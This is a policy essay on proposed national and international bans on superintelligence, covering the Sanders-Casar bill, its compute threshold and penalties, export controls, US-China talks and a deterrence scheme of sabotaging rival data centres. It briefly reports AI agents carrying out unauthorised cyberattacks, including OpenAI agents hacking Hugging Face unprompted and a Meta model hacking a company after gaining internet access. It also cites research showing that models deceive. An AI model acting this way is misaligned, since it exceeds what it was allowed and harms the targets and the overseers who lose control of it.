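Under MIRI's draft treaty, the United States and China would stop together. A national ban would stop one country's developers first, and its government would then have to persuade other countries to follow. The most prominent such proposal is Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar's Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, has proposed a British counterpart.

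### What the American bill would do

Reports disagree about when Sen. Bernie Sanders introduced the bill. MeriTalk, which covers government technology, says he did so on 3 September 2026, but a press release from his office that day, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, called the legislation "forthcoming". The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* says Sanders introduced the Senate bill, S. 5493, on 23 September, and Casar introduced the House bill, H.R. 10538, the next day.

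The bill would permanently ban superintelligence, and would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". These include the ability to deceive humans, modify the system's own functions, or help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, according to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規照比核武級可囚20年*, from the Hong Kong news site HK01, adds evading shutdown and carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks, and reports that the bill would also ban owning or funding such systems.

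A pause on "advanced AI" would start immediately. The term covers systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, according to Stan (2026) in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*. During the pause, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system, or deploy one that was not yet on the market. The pause would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set safety rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI, and its approval before each release.

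Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reports that company decision-makers and independent developers who recklessly broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison. Other employees could lose the right to work in the industry for ten years. The government could also seize the assets and intellectual property involved and force a company to dissolve, which the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty".

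These penalties make *c* in the inequality *g* > *p* × *c* very high for anyone within reach of an American court. A company with tens of billions of dollars in revenue might treat a fine as a business expense, but it could not treat dissolution that way. For a foreign developer with no staff, property or customers in the United States, *c* would still be close to zero.

### Whether existing models would be illegal

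The sponsors narrowed their definition of superintelligence within three weeks. The summary that Sanders and Casar published at the announcement, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range" of tasks, as well as systems that somebody could easily modify to do so. A prosecutor could plausibly have argued that Astra met that definition. The bill they later introduced covers systems that outperform humans in most domains or tasks.

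Even the narrower wording depends on which humans the court compares the models with. Frontier models already outperform an average person on many written tests, but outperforming the best expert in every field is much harder. The other half of the definition, the ability to plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment, is even harder to apply because nobody can test it directly. Regulators would have to infer it from milder experiments.

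The list of precursors is more likely to cover models already in use. OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July without being told to. MeriTalk reports that a Meta model also hacked another company after a mistake in a test gave it internet access. Both incidents look like unauthorised cyberattacks, and many experiments have shown that language models can deceive people. Read strictly, the bill would therefore forbid some existing products. The department might not have to destroy them, because it could order a company to modify a dangerous system or disconnect it from the internet.

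The compute threshold is clearer, and GPT-4 and dozens of later models exceed it. People could keep using the released models, but a ban on fine-tuning them, read literally, would also stop developers from fixing a newly discovered flaw by further training.

The same threshold would leave some strong AI models legal, including Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, which came close to GPT-5. If algorithmic progress kept cutting the compute needed for a given capability by two-thirds a year, a developer who stayed just below the threshold could match GPT-5 after about 1.8 years (ln 7 ÷ ln 3) and a model on Astra's scale after about 3.6 years (ln 50 ÷ ln 3). The head of the new department would adjust the threshold annually and could lower it, but the pause would begin before anyone held that post.

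The length of the pause would depend partly on Donald Trump, who dislikes it. The pause would last until the department was working, so he could not end it by ignoring the department, but he could end it by quickly hiring people who would write weak rules. The Department of Homeland Security opened in January 2003, two months after Congress created it, mostly by absorbing existing agencies. A department that had to recruit AI experts from the companies it was restraining would probably take longer.

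### The bill's chances after the November elections

The bill was still in committee in early November 2026. Bills that have not passed expire when a new Congress begins in January, and Sanders intends to reintroduce this one then, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*.

The new Congress will be friendlier to the bill. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Democrats won at least 259 of the 435 seats in the House and 56 of the 100 in the Senate. More than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres strongly influenced their vote. Yassamin Ansari, one of the bill's original backers in the House, wants a pause and a ban at the top of the Democratic agenda on the first day. But the party's leaders have not decided what to do about AI, and some incoming committee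 chairs are lobbying against a special panel on it because they want to keep the subject for themselves.

Trump could veto the bill until January 2029. If every member voted, overriding him would take 67 senators and 290 representatives. Even if every Democrat supported the bill, the sponsors would need 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republican representatives. Some Republicans might support it. Steve Bannon, Trump's former adviser, attended a conference on AI with Sanders in September, the Los Angeles Times reported. Current employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind have endorsed the bill. But supermajorities in both chambers look very unlikely before 2029.

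Sobel's bill faces a different obstacle. A bill from an individual British MP rarely becomes law unless the government gives it time for debate.

### Where the work could go

The draft treaty paper estimated that if the United States alone halted AI development, the nearest Chinese company could catch up in about six months. It could take less time if work moved abroad, because foreign developers would gain staff and hardware while US AI stayed at the same level.

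American engineers can take jobs abroad, and their employers could train models there unless the law clearly forbade it. American courts presume that a statute applies only inside the United States unless Congress indicates otherwise, a rule the Supreme Court applied in *Morrison v. National Australia Bank* (2010). A ban therefore needs to state that it covers American citizens, companies and their subsidiaries everywhere.

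Some of the necessary buildings are already under construction. In 2025 OpenAI and its partners announced a one-gigawatt data centre in Abu Dhabi, with the first 200 megawatts due in 2026. That first phase could power about 180,000 H100-equivalents at 1.1 kilowatts each, enough for a training run on Astra's scale.

Chips are easier to move than buildings. If a ban left American companies with chips they could no longer use for training, a foreign developer would need to buy only about 0.5% of the world's stock for such a training run. Nvidia would also want new customers for its future chips. A trained model is even easier to move than chips, since it can fit on a portable drive.

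A British ban would have different consequences. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but its parent company is American and has most of its data centres outside Britain. The ban could push researchers abroad while hardly reducing the computing power available to them.

Sanders and Casar's bill would make it American policy to seek international agreements against superintelligence, coordinate with allies and use export controls. Roll Call reports that the AI department would have to work with the State Department on such agreements. But the sponsors' summary describes export controls as a policy to pursue and lists no shipments that the bill itself would stop.

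An earlier bill that Sanders introduced in March, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), went further. It would halt the construction of new data centres until Congress passed AI safeguards. According to LegisLetter's *S. 4214*, it would also prohibit exports of chips, computers, networking equipment and storage for AI data centres or large-scale training to any country without comparable rules. A ban on superintelligence could include that clause and several others from the bill.

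| What could leave the country | A clause that would hinder it | Nearest American precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers | Forbid Americans to do the banned work abroad | A 2022 rule requires Americans to get a licence before helping Chinese factories make advanced chips |
| Chips | Stop exports to countries without a similar ban | The export clause in Sanders' March bill, which has not become law |
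| Rented computing power | Require licences for foreign data centres that use American chips | The November 2026 rule on Chinese customers |
| Trained parameters | Require licences to send them abroad | The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which the government did not enforce |

The rule about engineers can work quickly. Within a week of the 2022 announcement, ASML told its American employees to stop serving customers in China.

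The clause about chips would have the largest effect, because TSMC also has to follow American export rules. No country has a ban comparable to the one Sanders proposes, so at first the clause would cut off Britain and Japan as well as China. That would give their governments a strong reason to pass similar laws, but it would also send new customers to Huawei. Huawei makes so few advanced chips that this would take years to matter, but a permanent ban would have to last that long.

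These clauses could stop American resources from strengthening a foreign project, but not stop China from using the chips it has and making more. In the earlier worked example, a ban that stopped the cautious developer raised the total risk once the careless one's chance of success, *q*, passed 40 per cent. Given ten years without American competition, a Chinese developer's chance would probably be well above that. China's developers may not be the careless ones, but if they are, a permanent ban by the United States alone is hard to defend. A pause of a few months is easier to defend because, although it would use up much of the American lead, it would not give anyone else a long one.

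The ban would also have drawbacks at home. Daniel Castro, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank partly funded by technology companies, called it "a profound mistake" (ITIF, 2026). He said more capable AI could speed up medical research and lower costs for families. Casar answered such criticism by saying that the bill would not pause all AI and that he too was excited about medical breakthroughs. His answer is stronger for narrow medical systems than for general-purpose models, which the pause would stop regardless of their use.

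### Banning first or agreeing first

Casar acknowledges that some people, including some in the industry, oppose a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. According to Roll Call, he answered that no other industry relies on voluntary commitments based on a company's own tolerance for risk. This is a good reason to prefer laws to voluntary commitments, but it does not address what China would do during an American pause.

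Sanders gave a better answer when he told the Associated Press that the United States and China would have to cooperate, as Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev did on nuclear weapons. The treaty they signed in 1987 eliminated all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres and allowed inspectors to check. The United States had begun deploying new missiles of this kind in Western Europe in 1983 and kept them there during the negotiations, so each side had something to trade. The precedent supports a joint ban more than an American one that China might later copy.

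Congress could combine the two by passing a ban that took effect only once China had adopted an equivalent and accepted inspections. In an assurance game, such a law would let the United States show its willingness to stop without risking being the only one to do so. But the condition might never be met. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in 1996 but still cannot take effect, because 44 named countries must ratify it and the United States and China are among those that have not. Even so, only North Korea has carried out a nuclear test explosion since 1998, so governments can respect a rule that is not yet binding if they expect others to do the same.

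### Who might refuse

At the end of 2026, the United States was the most important country opposed to a worldwide ban. Trump told the UN General Assembly in September that he rejected a "globalist scheme to control" AI. He described AI as a race with a single winner and promised to keep the United States ahead of China. The next day his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that governments should avoid new international bodies that could hold back innovation, according to Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As "Super Intelligence"* (2026).

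On 29 September Trump also ordered federal agencies to call all AI "Super Intelligence". The order did not change existing law, and Sanders and Casar's bill has its own definition of the term. But the order makes the debate more confusing, because American officials who promote "super intelligence" may mean a chatbot or an image classifier.

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* of October 2025 has not changed this position. Bannon and Susan Rice, a former adviser to Democratic presidents, both signed it, which shows that a ban has support across party lines, but the signatures do not bind governments. The statement is a single sentence and does not explain what the countries that stop should do about one that doesn't.

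China's published policy is more favourable to international rules than Trump's, but it does not endorse a halt. The Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi Jinping announced in October 2023, calls for AI to remain under human control. It also opposes both forming exclusive groups to obstruct other countries' AI development and disrupting supply chains through "unilateral coercive measures". Beijing would see an American ban enforced with chip controls as doing both, unless China had helped to write it.

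China's economic plans also depend on AI. In August 2025 the State Council set targets for the adoption of AI agents and smart devices of more than 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. Those targets concern the use of AI, so China could meet them with systems well short of superintelligence. A 2017 development plan is harder to reconcile with a halt, because its goal is for China to become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030.

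Chinese scientists have gone further than their government. In March 2024, Chinese and Western experts met in Beijing as part of the International Dialogues on AI Safety and drew up a list of "red lines". The signatories, who included the Turing Award winner Andrew Yao, agreed that no AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval, seek power, help design weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks on its own, or deceive its makers. Their list is very close to the precursor list in Sanders and Casar's bill, which suggests that experts in the two countries could agree on what to forbid, though Yao and his colleagues do not speak for the Communist Party.

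The two governments have so far agreed to less. In November 2024 Xi and President Joe Biden affirmed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. After Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, the United States announced a channel for discussing AI incidents and a regular dialogue, with the next exchange due by November, according to Reuters. The channel could help keep a repeat of the Hugging Face incident from becoming a diplomatic crisis, but it does not limit what either country may train. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, wanted the two leaders to agree on "basic inspections and safety standards", which would be a first step towards the verification that a joint ban needs.

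If the United States and China both agreed to a ban, refusal by other states would matter much less. France and Saudi Arabia have each trained a model above 10²⁵ FLOP, but neither makes advanced AI chips. A government that Washington and Beijing both refused to supply would have only the chips it already had.

### Making it worthwhile to join

Andrea Miotti, who runs the British campaign group ControlAI, argues for passing national laws first and then building international enforcement on top of them. *A Narrow Path* (2024), which he co-wrote, proposes preventing superintelligence for 20 years. Countries would first ban it at home, along with AI systems that improve other AI systems or can break out of the environments their developers run them in. They would then create an international body to keep the rules stable, and only afterwards try to build powerful AI that people could control.

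Starting with national bans lets a government ask others to match its own ban without hypocrisy. But until the international stage begins, only the countries that moved first bear the disadvantages of a ban. For the plan to work, that interval must be short or the early members must include China.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, suggests how to reduce the number of states that refuse. Members stopped trading in those chemicals with countries outside the treaty, so staying out meant losing suppliers and customers. Richer members also paid poorer ones to change their factories. Every country in the UN eventually joined. The export clause in Sanders' March bill creates the same kind of incentive, because a country could regain access to American chips by passing similar rules.

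The comparison makes an AI ban look easier than it would be. Chemical companies were already developing substitutes, and the leading American manufacturer came to support the treaty. A government that wants an advantage over its enemies has no substitute for superintelligence. Access to chips and approved AI might persuade Britain or the United Arab Emirates, but China needs American goodwill less and already does without the best chips.

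### Sabotage and the risk of war

Some advocates would use force if sanctions failed. Yudkowsky wrote in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down* (Time, March 2023) that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike, and that nuclear-armed allies should accept some risk of nuclear war to prevent large training runs.

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang rely on the same threat, but without a treaty. Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to head Google, and Wang headed the data company Scale AI at the time. They think a voluntary moratorium would be too hard to verify and enforce. They expect deterrence to hold rivals back because no great power could tolerate another gaining sole control of superintelligence. They call this scheme Mutual Assured AI Malfunction.

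1. Each power spies on the other's AI projects.
2. If one makes a bid for dominance, the other sabotages it covertly, for example by corrupting a training run.
3. If that fails, it attacks the data centre's power supply or cooling through computer networks.
4. As a last resort, it bombs the data centre.

Each side knows the other can do this, so neither should bother making the bid. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want governments to keep the threat stable by explaining in advance what they would attack, building data centres away from cities, and allowing inspections that distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary ones.

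Their scheme has one advantage over a ban by a single country, which is that a holdout would face consequences even if it had agreed to nothing. But its name misleadingly recalls mutual assured destruction. Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an unmistakable attack, whereas this scheme requires a government to strike first, based on intelligence about what a rival's computers are doing. From outside, a training run for a medical model might look much the same as one aimed at superintelligence.

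Sabotage also tends to delay a programme rather than end it. The Stuxnet computer virus, which the United States and Israel are widely believed to have created, destroyed about a thousand Iranian centrifuges around 2009 and 2010, and Iran soon replaced them. If an attacker destroyed a data centre, copies of the half-trained model might survive on drives elsewhere. Because American companies own most of the world's AI compute, the scheme would expose more American targets than Chinese ones.

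The risk of war can be compared with the risk that an attack would prevent. Suppose a holdout's project has a 30 per cent chance of building superintelligence, and success would bring a 40 per cent risk of disaster, as for the careless developer in the earlier example. The project then carries a 12 per cent risk of disaster. An attack that halved the project's chance of success would remove six percentage points of that risk, so it would make matters worse if it had more than a 6 per cent chance of starting an equally disastrous war. If superintelligence were 95 per cent likely to end in disaster, the attack would make matters worse only if its chance of starting such a war were above about 14 per cent.

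People who are more afraid of superintelligence can therefore justify more dangerous attacks. Two governments might also reach opposite conclusions about the same project, and the one that owned it might see an attack as an unprovoked act of war. An attack on a small state without nuclear weapons might still remove more risk than it added, but an attack on China or the United States would be much less likely to.
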